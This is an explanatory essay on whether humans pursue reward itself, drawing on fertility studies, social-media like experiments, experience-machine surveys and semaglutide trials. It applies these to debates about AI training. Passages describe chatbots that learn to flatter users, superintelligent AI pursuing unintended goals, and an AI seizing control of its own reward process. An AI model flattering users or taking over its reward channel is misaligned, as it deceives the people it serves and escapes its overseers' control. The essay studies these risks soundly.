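Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants listed in Swedish registers up to the end of 2009. Children from small families did better at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more. School marks were 0.33 standard deviations higher in families with one or two children than in families with seven or more. Most of these advantages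 lasted into the grandchildren's and great-grandchildren's generations, and they were greatest in families that were already well off.

To see whether these advantages led to more descendants, Goodman and colleagues calculated a score for each person in the original group:

estimated fitness = sum, over all living descendants, of (relatedness × expected number of further children)

Relatedness is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild and so on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman has two children, both too old to have more children of their own, and four young grandchildren who can each expect to have 1.9 children. Her score is 4 × 0.25 × 1.9 = 1.9. A neighbour with four children and eight such grandchildren scores 3.8. If growing up in a large family made it harder for the neighbour's children to marry or have children, her lead would shrink and might disappear.

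In Sweden, estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number of children a person had, with no sign of levelling off in the largest families. The number of children alone explained 71% of the variation in estimated fitness. People who grew up in families of seven or more scored slightly higher than those from families of one or two. The group averaged 1.7 children per person, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

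Conditions were different when many children died young. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They found evidence that having more offspring reduced those offspring's own survival or reproduction.

The Swedish result has some weaknesses. Goodman and colleagues could not assign family sizes at random, so parents of large families may have differed from other parents in health or in how much they liked family life, and may have passed these traits on. The score also assumes that the birth and death rates of 2009 will continue. Sweden has an unusually strong welfare state, which may protect children with many siblings. But the researchers note that shorter studies in other rich countries also found no reproductive benefit from small families.

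### Status as the proxy

If small families don't increase fitness, some other motive must explain them. Goodman and colleagues' results are consistent with the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit births when having children conflicts with that goal. For most of human history, wealth and status closely predicted how many of a person's children survived and reproduced. Now almost all children survive and few people are too poor to have any, but a modern labour market offers nearly endless opportunities to compete for wealth and status.

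Children have also become more expensive. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* points out that children no longer help produce the family's food or income, relatives who might have looked after them live further away, and the skills they need take many years of education. Parents who want a child to do well therefore have good reason to stop at one or two.

On Kaplan's account, low fertility is a proxy failure in which the failed proxy is status, and contraception is only a tool for pursuing it. A couple who postpone children for ten years to build their careers may work long hours and get little pleasure from it. They may be pursuing status because selection made it rewarding, but their behavior looks very unlike that of a rat pressing a lever for a reward.

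### People still want children

Most people want children. In a 2022 survey of adults in Michigan, about 22% neither had children nor wanted any, while the rest had them, wanted them or were undecided. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, argues from such figures that contraception is a poor example of people abandoning what natural selection gave them. A desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because newborns soon die without care. Sotala therefore thinks that people also evolved desires to have children and to care for them, and that people still have both.

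People also limited their families long before modern contraception. Sotala cites anthropologists' reports on South American foragers. The Aché of Paraguay disposed of about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, Bugos and McCarthy recorded that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Parents who carry small children from camp to camp can manage fewer of them than farmers, whose children soon start to work. A gentler method is to delay the next pregnancy. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025) reports that this happens among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, where mothers carry their children for longer in areas with many predators.

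Sotala concludes that people evolved to weigh children against other things they want, and still do. If this is right, a couple who stop at two children are not exploiting a reward. The Swedish data qualify this conclusion because they show that this weighing now leaves people with far fewer descendants than they could have, so an evolved way of making decisions can work as before but no longer serve fitness.

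Culture influences the decision too. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* examines French people born between 1922 and 1971. Among the older women, those from large families were less likely than others to have exactly two children. This difference disappeared as the two-child family became the norm, although women from large families remained more likely to have a third child. Reward functions that evolved over thousands of generations cannot explain why so many couples settled on the same number within a few decades. A reinforcement learner could learn such a norm if it found other people's approval rewarding, but we would still need to know why people approved of two children in particular.

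Wanting children is also different from wanting to pass on genes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, becomes immune to every illness and lives much longer. They expect that nearly all parents would eventually choose it, even though it would end their genetic line. This is only a prediction, but people who adopt, or who have a baby from a donated egg, show that people can want a child who is not genetically related to them.

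### The argument about training AI

Many writers on AI treat contraception as a warning. Developers train systems such as chatbots by adjusting billions of internal numbers until their behaviour scores well. Developers do not specify the systems' goals directly, just as natural selection did not give people a desire for fitness.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the comparison with a squirrel in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on their book's website. A squirrel that wanted only to spread its genes could store nuts because it understood winter, hunger and mating. That would require a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive the winter long before any of them could have evolved one. A simple urge to hide nuts was much easier for selection to find. They argue that AI training likewise strengthens whatever internal mechanism most easily produces good scores, whether or not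 it matches what the developers intended.

Training data can also fit more than one goal. A chatbot that tries to help its users and one that tries to make them say they have been helped may behave identically for a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares think some chatbots have acquired a drive to flatter users in this way, which becomes dangerous when a user is close to psychosis. They think greater intelligence makes the problem worse because it creates new options, as technology did when it gave people sweets and birth control. They conclude that a superintelligent AI trained by such methods would pursue strange goals and cause human extinction as a side effect.

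Contraception supports only part of this argument. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares hopes nobody will dispute that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. He separates this from the more controversial claim that the future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. The argument requires only that an AI seek something other than what its developers intended, which need not be reward.

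### Has evolution failed?

Some critics deny that the human case is a failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes in the world. *Biomimetic alignment* suggests studying how genes keep brains working in the genes' interest, in case AI developers can learn from it. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace argues that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity may do extremely well by that standard if it spreads to other galaxies.

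Readers of Grace's essay objected that natural selection depends on *relative* fitness. A gene that leaves more copies than its rivals can spread even while it drives the whole population towards extinction. A large human population therefore doesn't show that individuals pursue fitness. Much of the population's growth came from medicine and sanitation that kept children alive, which parents welcomed because they loved their children.

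Sotala objects that fitness was never what selection aimed at. It is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait. In one of Sotala's examples, a breeder who likes light-coloured moths starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, but only 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each of these moths passes on 100 gene copies, the numbers change as follows:

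| Version of the colour gene | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The light version has the higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to produce fitness rather than light moths. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Dark moths did better in England's sooty industrial cities because birds found them harder to see, and light moths did better again once the air was cleaner. By the same reasoning, selection favoured people who cared for their children, and people still do. Sotala therefore thinks the human case is weak evidence that an AI trained to care about human values would keep caring about them.

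One reply is that the changes in moth colour were not arbitrary. The breeder could have preferred any colour, but in the wild each colour spread because it helped moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better description of what selection favoured than any one colour. The argument about AI depends only on the observation that the same human desires led to many descendants in one environment and lead to fewer in another, not on calling fitness a target.

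Sotala accepts the modest claim that a desire created by training may have different effects in new surroundings, and that developers should expect this. But Sotala rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has changed almost unrecognisably from what selection produced, and that AI behaviour will therefore change just as drastically. Falling birth rates cannot show whether human behaviour has changed that much, because the change looks drastic if we count descendants and modest if we ask what people want.

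### Two levels of learning

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to the comparison itself. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he emphasises that evolution supplies only a person's learning system and reward circuitry. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, and selection cannot correct what the person learns during that time.

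Pope therefore denies that modern people are like a system trained in one environment and used in another. A prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are two separate learners with similar starting equipment and different experiences. When the office worker eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and buys more, the learning process has worked normally. Similarly, someone who has used contraception throughout adult life learned to enjoy sex that did not lead to pregnancy, and never learned to seek sex as a way to have children.

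AI developers have more control than evolution had, because they choose the data as well as the rewards and can step in when training goes wrong. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022; AGI means artificial general intelligence), Pope argues that the relation between a person's reward circuitry and the values they learn from it is a better guide to AI than evolution is. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* compares evolution to the whole field of AI research, and one person's lifetime to the training of one system.

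*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that explaining one development in human history does not make evolution irrelevant. By that standard, we would have to give up most arguments from historical examples, since the details always differ. Another reply is that developers can use their control badly. If they reward a chatbot whenever users approve of its answers, it might learn to flatter users. By Pope's account, the learning process worked normally here too, since the chatbot learned exactly what was rewarded, but the developers still have a chatbot they did not want.

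## Likes, points and goals that people adopt

If people have fewer children partly for the sake of status, as Kaplan's theory holds, then social rewards can compete with much older ones. People also work for social rewards that their ancestors never had, such as points in a computer game or a *like*, the click with which a social media user approves someone else's post. They do so even though neither reward feeds them or acts on the brain as a drug does.

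### Likes and the timing of posts

Commentators often compare social media to a Skinner box, where posting is like pressing the lever and likes are the food. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested this comparison on more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. Animals that can choose when to press a lever press faster when they get food at a higher rate, because they lose more food by pausing. People who receive likes at a higher rate should likewise leave shorter gaps between posts.

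In the model, a person waits for a time τ (tau), posts a picture and receives R likes. The prediction error is then

δ = R − C/τ − R̄ × τ

C/τ is the effort of posting, which rises as the gap between posts, τ, gets shorter. R̄ is the average net reward the person has come to expect, so R̄ × τ is the reward they expect to miss by waiting. For a given number of likes, the sum of these two terms is lowest when the gap is the square root of C ÷ R̄. If C is 4 and R̄ is 1 per day, the best gap is two days. If R̄ rises to 4, the best gap is one day.

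The simulated person finds a good gap by trial and error. If lengthening the gap led to a positive error, the model lengthens it further, and if it led to a negative error, the model shortens it. A rise in R̄ also shortens the gap directly.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to each user and compared periods when the user's estimated R̄ was high with periods when it was low.

| Site | Users | How much shorter the gaps were when R̄ was high |
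|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 2,039 | 18%, or about 8 hours |
| Men's fashion forum | 543 | 8% |
| Women's fashion forum | 773 | 16% |
| Gardening forum | 813 | 18% |

For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. However, R̄ was estimated partly from the same people's earlier posting times, so the test is not fully independent. Past likes also helped to predict the next gap between posts, even after the researchers took past gaps into account. Something else could still affect both likes and posting times. For example, someone on holiday may take better pictures and also post them sooner.

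To deal with this problem, an experiment let 176 people post memes (amusing captioned pictures) whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. They believed that other participants were giving them likes, but the researchers drew the numbers at random, from 0 to 9 per post in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other. The gaps between posts were 10.9% longer when likes were scarce. Likes therefore influence posting, but the effect is modest given that the average number of likes differed more than threefold between the halves.

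People with more Instagram followers responded less to likes in the experiment, and on Instagram each like seemed to reward them less. Lindström and colleagues accept that people post for other reasons too, such as expressing themselves or keeping up relationships.

Their model covers when people post but not what they post. In 2021 William Brady and colleagues examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and found that people who received more likes and shares for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. However, Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which users wrote worse posts after others rated their earlier ones down, whereas a simple reinforcement learner should have improved.

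In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted the same kind of model to 7,718 Instagram users aged about 13 to 19 and 8,895 aged about 30 to 39. The adolescents' average learning rate, which measures how strongly likes change a person's posting, was 44% higher than the adults', but rates varied so much within each group that the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time. The adolescents also posted less often than the adults, although their posts received about twice as many likes.

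In an experiment with 194 people, a sudden drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood about twice as much as adults', but its effect on posting speed did not differ between the two groups. Measuring reward by how people feel can therefore lead to a different conclusion from measuring it by what they do.

### Meaningless images as success

Likes at least appear to come from other people, but McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, tested whether an outcome with no history could serve as a reward. Before each choice, they told participants which of two unfamiliar fractals (intricate abstract patterns) would count as success for that choice. Participants learned from the fractals which choices were right, though less well than they learned from points.

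The final version of the study, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022), reports that the patterns produced reward-like signals in brain circuits associated with dopamine. These signals were more reliable when regions behind the forehead had been more active while the person took in the goal. The scans measure blood flow, so they cannot show that dopamine neurons fired. In one part of the striatum, the prediction-error signal for goal patterns was not statistically significant.

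Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (2023), studied why people learn less well from patterns than from points. They adapted Collins's task, in which people learn which key goes with each picture, and used six pictures at a time. A correct key earned a point in some blocks and, in others, produced the pattern that the screen had just labelled as the goal. Participants also had to press a separate key to collect each point or goal pattern, which showed whether they had recognised it.

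| Goal pattern | People | Correct choices with points | Correct choices with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

People almost always recognised the goal pattern, so they had not forgotten what they were looking for. Keeping the pattern constant removed most of the difference, which suggests that holding a new goal in mind uses working memory that people need for learning the keys. The patterns also seem to have been slightly weaker rewards than points. On a five-point scale, participants rated how rewarding it felt to get them at about 3.4, compared with 3.6 for points.

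If people have to hold a goal in mind, a goal they can sum up in a few words should take less effort. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), Molinaro and Collins showed 51 people simple figures that differed in shape, colour and filling. In some blocks, a single feature identified every goal figure, such as being filled in. In others, people had to consider all three features. They saw each goal figure equally often in both kinds of block, but were better at learning which keys to press when the rule was simple. In another experiment, learning got steadily worse as the number of goal patterns in a block rose from one to four.

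These participants apparently created a new reward function within minutes. Molinaro and Collins therefore treat outcomes that match a current goal as a distinct class of reward.

People can even learn from an outcome that normally means failure. In *When 0 is good* (2025), Pan, Molinaro and Collins told 90 people to aim for "+0" instead of "+1" in some blocks of trials. Participants chose the correct key 77% of the time when "+0" was the goal and 83% when "+1" was. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (2019), Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav asked people to pick either the best or the worst item in a set. They found that brain activity earlier researchers had taken as a sign of reward mostly reflected how well an item fitted the task. The scans also contained separate signals of how rewarding the items were, so the goal had not replaced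 ordinary evaluation.

None of this proves that people used reinforcement learning to reach these goals. The model that best fitted Pan's data combined working memory with a habit of repeating earlier choices, right or wrong, as in Collins's reanalysis of similar experiments. In this kind of task, a person can treat the goal pattern only as a sign that the last key was correct. The scans are better evidence that the patterns acted as rewards, particularly since McDougle's task sometimes gave inaccurate feedback, which made it harder to succeed by remembering a single answer.

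### A win that is worth less

Goals can also distort how much people value ordinary rewards. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalysed an experiment in which 800 people learned to choose between symbols. In one pair, the better symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one did so 25% of the time. Another pair had the same chances but a prize of 1 point. Later, people chose between the worse symbol from the 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from the 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They chose the 10-point symbol only 42% of the time, although it was worth more.

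Molinaro and Collins explain this by adding a reward for success to the points:

reward = ω × success + (1 − ω) × points

Success is 1 if the person did as well as they could have and 0 if not, and ω (omega) is its weight in the reward. The average estimate of ω was 0.56, which leaves a weight of 0.44 for points. If every win counts as a success and points are scaled so that 10 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0.1, a win in the 10-point pair gives a reward of 0.56 + 0.44 = 1, and a win in the 1-point pair gives 0.56 + 0.044 = 0.604. The symbol that wins 10 points a quarter of the time then has a value of 0.25, and the symbol that wins 1 point three-quarters of the time has a value of about 0.45. A learner that counted only points would value them at 0.25 and 0.075.

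Another explanation is that the brain rescales each outcome to the range available at the time, so that the best outcome in any pair counts as 1. Rescaling also makes the less valuable symbol look better. The goal model fitted best for 34% of participants and the rescaling model for 19%, with the rest divided among three other models. Molinaro and Collins then ran a new experiment to separate the two explanations, and the goal model again did better.

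On their account, success among the options at hand is a proxy for earning many points. The proxy is accurate while a person keeps choosing within the same pair, but it fails when they have to compare options from different pairs.

### Past pairings or present goals

There are two main explanations of why likes, points and patterns are rewarding. The older one treats them as *secondary reinforcers*, stimuli that become rewarding through being paired with something that already is, with money as the usual example. On this account, likes get their value from social approval, which may be innately rewarding. Rigoli (2025) notes in *On the origin of the reward function* that very young children seek closeness and shared attention in every culture studied.

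A secondary reinforcer can become rewarding in itself. Rigoli describes an experiment in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water repellent by pairing it with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, so they seem to have valued the cue for itself. Similarly, a person who at first wanted approval might come to want a high number of likes for its own sake.

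According to the newer explanation, adopting a goal changes what counts as reward for a person. The outcome need not have been linked to reward before, and people can take their goals from instructions or from watching what others pursue.

The explanations make different predictions about how quickly a pattern should gain and lose value. If value comes from past pairings, an unfamiliar pattern should have none, and a pattern that has often meant success should keep some after the goal changes. If value comes from the goal, a pattern should become rewarding as soon as someone adopts the goal and stop being rewarding when they drop it. McDougle's patterns worked as rewards at once, and Pan's participants learned from zeros even though past experience should have taught them to avoid zeros. But experience also had some effect. People did worse with zeros than with ones, and those who had the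 same goal pattern throughout came to like it more than the other pattern, although they had no preference at the start.

Success itself could still be a secondary reinforcer. Adults praise children thousands of times for doing what they were asked to do, so any sign of having done it might acquire the value of praise. These experiments cannot rule that out, because an experimenter set every goal. In a stronger test, people would choose goals in private, with nobody to see whether they succeeded, and the experimenter would then make approval less attractive to them, as nausea made sugar water less attractive to the rats. If reaching the goal still produced a normal reward signal but a compliment no longer did, the value of success would not depend on approval.

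Researchers could tell users that a computer program generates their likes. People who want approval should soon lose interest. If some kept seeking likes, the number itself would have become valuable to them, either because it had been paired with approval in the past or because they had made it their goal. The researchers could then ask these people to collect as few likes as possible. A low number should become rewarding immediately if the value came from their goal, but they should still be drawn to high numbers if it came from years of pairings.

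### Curiosity and effort

People also give up tokens or time for information they cannot use. In 2009 Min Jeong Kang and colleagues gave people 50 trivia questions and 25 tokens. Each token could be exchanged for one answer, so people could see at most half the answers. Other participants could see an answer by waiting up to 25 seconds. In both groups, the more curious people said they were about a question, the more likely they were to spend a token or wait for the answer. Brain scans of another group showed more activity in part of the striatum when people read questions that made them curious.

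Trivia may be useful in a later conversation, but the information offered in a 2016 study by Daniel Bennett and colleagues had no such use. Participants gave up some of their winnings to learn the result of a lottery early, although they would learn it soon anyway and could not change it.

Rigoli counts curiosity among the innate motives, because very young children seek out new and surprising things even when they gain nothing else by it. Information could otherwise be seen as a secondary reinforcer, since it often leads to food, money or safety. In Singh's simulations, a reward for novelty led agents to food that they would have missed without it, which suggests why selection might favour such a motive. A person who reads trivia all evening may get this reward without learning anything useful, but that alone does not make it exploitation, because curiosity only has to be useful on average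 over a long time.

Effort is harder to explain, because reinforcement-learning models, including Lindström's, usually subtract it from reward. In an experiment that Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely published in 2012, 52 people either assembled a plain storage box or inspected an assembled one, then bid to keep it. The people who had built their box bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. In another experiment, people who had to stop before the last steps bid much less than people who finished. An unfinished box is worth less anyway, but the result also fits the idea that people value having reached a goal and that effort alone is not enough.

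Past rewards can make effort itself more attractive. In 2022 Georgia Clay and colleagues rewarded some people according to how much mental effort they put into a task. These people later chose harder arithmetic problems than others, even though they earned nothing for solving them. Effort had apparently become a secondary reinforcer, which could help explain why people run marathons and do crosswords.

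### Approval through a new channel

Whether seeking likes is exploitation depends on what the reward for approval evolved to track. In small groups, people whom others approved of probably got more help with food, children and enemies. Even Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey often evolved a reward for company, which seems to have helped protect them. A like from a friend is still some evidence of whether that friend would help, so a person who enjoys it is pursuing approval in the ordinary way, through a new medium.

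Likes are more like a sweetener when no approval lies behind them. Participants in Lindström's experiment posted faster for likes that no person had given, but they did not know this and had little chance to find out in 25 minutes. Mice also drank as much sweetener as sugar until they learned the difference from gut signals. Users with many followers may get less out of each like because they have learned that a stranger's click means little, or because they have grown used to likes. Buying likes from fake accounts just to enjoy the number would be a clear case of exploitation, but most people who buy likes probably want to impress customers or other users instead.

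*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives compulsive "doomscrolling", or endless reading of bad news, as an example of wireheading. It is not wireheading in the strict sense, because the reward still comes from words and pictures on a screen, but it could be exploitation if the reader learns nothing worth knowing.

Companies also influence how much reward people find on social media. They decide whether to count likes, who sees the count and which posts reach the largest audience, and they earn more when people stay longer. The features that keep people on a site don't necessarily help them maintain friendships. Since 2021 Instagram has let users hide like counts, so they can limit this reward.

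Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested whether giving up Facebook leaves people worse off, as it should if social media mostly gave them the benefits that approval used to bring. In an experiment with 2,743 users, published in 2020, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This group spent more time with friends and family, and their wellbeing rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than the others did. Yet before the experiment, a typical user had asked for about $100 to give it up for that long.

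The experiment covers everything people do on Facebook, including reading news and arranging to meet, so it cannot isolate the effect of likes. It suggests that many people overestimate how much the site benefits them. The average effect was small enough that likes could be ordinary contact with friends for most users and a poor substitute for that contact for some.

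## People who turn down pleasure they could have

Many Facebook users seem to accept a reward that does them little good. People also refuse things they expect to enjoy, which is a more serious problem for the claim that they ultimately seek the reward signal. Someone with that aim should accept any trustworthy offer of much more of it.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described the offer of a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved. While they are connected, they do not know that none of it is real. In this version, users come out every two years. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, people connect for life. Trustworthy aliens provide machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

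Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug into his experience machine. He used this against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. The aim claim is about what people seek, which may differ from what is good for them. Refusals still count against it, because the machine would supply far more pleasure than ordinary life, and presumably more of whatever signal the brain treats as reward.

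Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 preferred reality. Some of their reasons are consistent with the claim that people aim at reward. About a third of those who refused rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which a reward maximiser might also say. Even without these answers, about half of the students refused.

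### How the wording changes the answer

Refusals might also come from *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He told students to imagine they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. One group of 24 read that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. A second group learned nothing about their real lives, and a third read that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

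Weijers also tried to weaken the bias by asking students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant feelings without changing what they perceive. That same year, in *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers presented a clearer version of the original choice to 140 Americans online. Another 101 read that all their friends and family had already connected to machines of their own.

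| Situation | Chose life without the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine | 84% |
| Short version of Nozick's machine | 71% |
| Pill | 47% |
| Already connected; real life is in prison | 13% |
| Already connected; no description of real life | 54% |
| Already connected; real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| Choosing for a stranger who is used to both lives | 45% |
| Clearer version of the machine | 58% |
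| Clearer version, after friends and family have connected | 32% |

The prison version reveals little about status quo bias, because staying in the machine is both more familiar and more pleasant. In the more informative Monaco version, half of the students turned down a real and luxurious life, apparently because it was not the life they knew. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still holds that status quo bias and fear of risk may explain much of the response to Nozick.

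Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know. When Basil Smith emphasised in 2011 that leaving meant starting their lives again, 71% of people chose to stay, compared with 59% in a similar test by De Brigard. In Weijers's American results, the share who refused the machine fell by 26 percentage points once friends and family had gone, which also suggests that relationships matter a great deal.

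The share who preferred reality was about 40 percentage points lower when people chose for a stranger than in Nozick's scenario. Weijers attributes 12 of those points to making both lives equally familiar, 12 to choosing for someone else, and 16 to removing other distractions from the story. Familiarity therefore explains some of the refusals, but not most. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, so the 12 points attributed to familiarity could be an underestimate.

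Whether people refuse because they value reality or because they dislike change matters much more for Nozick's argument than for the aim claim. A person who gives up a great deal of pleasure to keep a familiar life is not maximising reward, whatever their reasons. Status quo bias therefore weakens the case against hedonism but does little to support the aim claim.

The pill is a better test of the aim claim than the machine because it more closely resembles wireheading and lets people keep their work and friends. About half of the participants accepted it. Many people thus seem willing to get extra pleasure from an artificial source if they can stay in contact with the world.

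Other studies compare a real life with a simulated one that feels exactly the same. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked participants which of two such lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90% picked the real one. A pure reward maximiser would have no preference. However, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, so even those who thought so had to pick one.

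Also, nobody had to give up any pleasure to give these answers. Weijers's American participants said only what would be best for them, not what they would do. People who refuse pleasure in real life give up more.

### Refusing drugs and food

In the American survey from the early 1990s that measured rates of dependence, about 16% of people had ever tried cocaine, and fewer than 2% had tried heroin. Many of the others must have heard that these drugs feel extremely good, but many never had the chance to try them, and others feared arrest, overdose or addiction.

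More than 80% of the American soldiers Lee Robins interviewed said that someone had offered them heroin in Vietnam, yet over half of the enlisted men tried neither heroin nor opium there. We do not know how much pleasure they expected, so some may have refused because they thought they would not like the drugs.

A model-free learner would also decline a drug it had never tried, because it would have no stored value for taking it. So people who have enjoyed a drug and then decline it are a bigger problem for the aim claim than people who have never tried it.

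Food is a clearer case, since everyone has tried it. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland while demanding to be treated as political prisoners. Bobby Sands, the first to die, lasted 66 days. Prison staff kept bringing the men meals. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, food becomes more rewarding the further the body is from its set point, so the men were refusing a growing reward. Hunger often fades after the first days of a fast, which may have made this easier than the theory implies. But six of the ten began refusing food only after Sands died, knowing that the government might let them die too.

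### Medicines that weaken craving

Some people deliberately make a reward weaker. Drinkers can take naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors and makes alcohol less rewarding for many people. They can also take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink. The benefit of naltrexone is modest. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, cite an analysis in which people given naltrexone injections had about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than those given a placebo.

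Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) report in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* that fewer than 2% of Americans with alcohol use disorder receive medication for it. They blame stigma, the small number of approved medicines and low awareness of them, so the figure does not show that the rest want to keep their craving.

More people now take GLP-1 medicines such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity, but some patients noticed that they also wanted less alcohol. An early trial of a related drug, exenatide, found no overall reduction in heavy drinking, although the drug reduced the brain's response to pictures of alcohol and other cues. Three trials of semaglutide followed in 2025 and 2026. The third, run by Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado, used tablets. *When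 weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) compares the results.

| Trial | Participants | Better than placebo | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendershot and colleagues | 48 people not seeking treatment | Alcohol drunk in the laboratory, drinks per drinking day, heavy drinking days, weekly craving | Drinks per day overall, number of drinking days |
| Klausen and colleagues | 108 people with obesity who sought treatment | Heavy drinking days, total alcohol, craving | Days without alcohol, smoking |
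| Schacht and colleagues | People who sought treatment, with or without obesity | Heavy drinking days, everyday craving, harm from drinking | Craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory, drinks per day overall |

In Hendershot's laboratory session, participants could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before their first drink. Semaglutide did not change how long they waited or whether they drank at all, so there is no sign that it made them more patient. It did reduce how much they drank once they started, although only 25 people provided complete data.

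Klausen's trial in Copenhagen compared semaglutide with placebo over 26 weeks, and both groups could also have talking therapy. Participants began with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. The share of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjustment for differences at the start, the fall was 13.7 points larger with semaglutide, or about four days a month. Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo.

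More than half of the semaglutide group felt nauseous, compared with 7% of the placebo group, so many participants could probably guess which treatment they were getting. That might have influenced what they reported. However, a blood marker of recent drinking also fell in the semaglutide group and did not change in the placebo group.

Researchers do not know how much of semaglutide's effect on drinking comes from making alcohol less rewarding. Singh and Das note that people might drink less because they feel sick, fill up sooner or lose weight. In the Copenhagen trial, people who lost more weight on semaglutide also tended to cut their heavy drinking more. Schacht's main measure was how strongly alcohol cues made people crave a drink, and semaglutide did no better than placebo on it, according to the medical news outlet AJMC (2026). It is therefore too early to describe semaglutide simply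 as a drug that reduces wanting.

The trials measure what the medicine does, but the claim about people's aims depends more on why they take it. Hendershot and colleagues excluded anyone who was trying to drink less, so their participants had not chosen to weaken a craving. Klausen's participants had made that choice, and they volunteered for weekly injections without pay. Five people left the placebo group because they had obtained a prescription for semaglutide, though they may have wanted it mainly to lose weight.

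The same ambiguity affects a survey described in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026), which covered 2,009 American adults, 368 of whom had taken a GLP-1 medicine. Nearly half of those who drank when they started the medicine said they cut back within three months. Most presumably took it for their weight or diabetes, so drinking less was a side effect. But people who take it to lose weight are still choosing to reduce their appetite for food, a primary reinforcer.

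It is unclear how long such changes last. Singh and Das write that no randomised trial has shown lasting abstinence or any benefit after people stop taking the medicine.

### Does reward become the goal?

Whether a reinforcement learner aims at reward also matters for AI safety, because an AI system that wanted reward for its own sake might seize control of the process that provides it. Several AI safety researchers have used people as evidence on this question. Suppose a friend at a party offers cocaine to a woman who has never taken it. She believes it would feel wonderful, but she also has a young daughter whom she loves.

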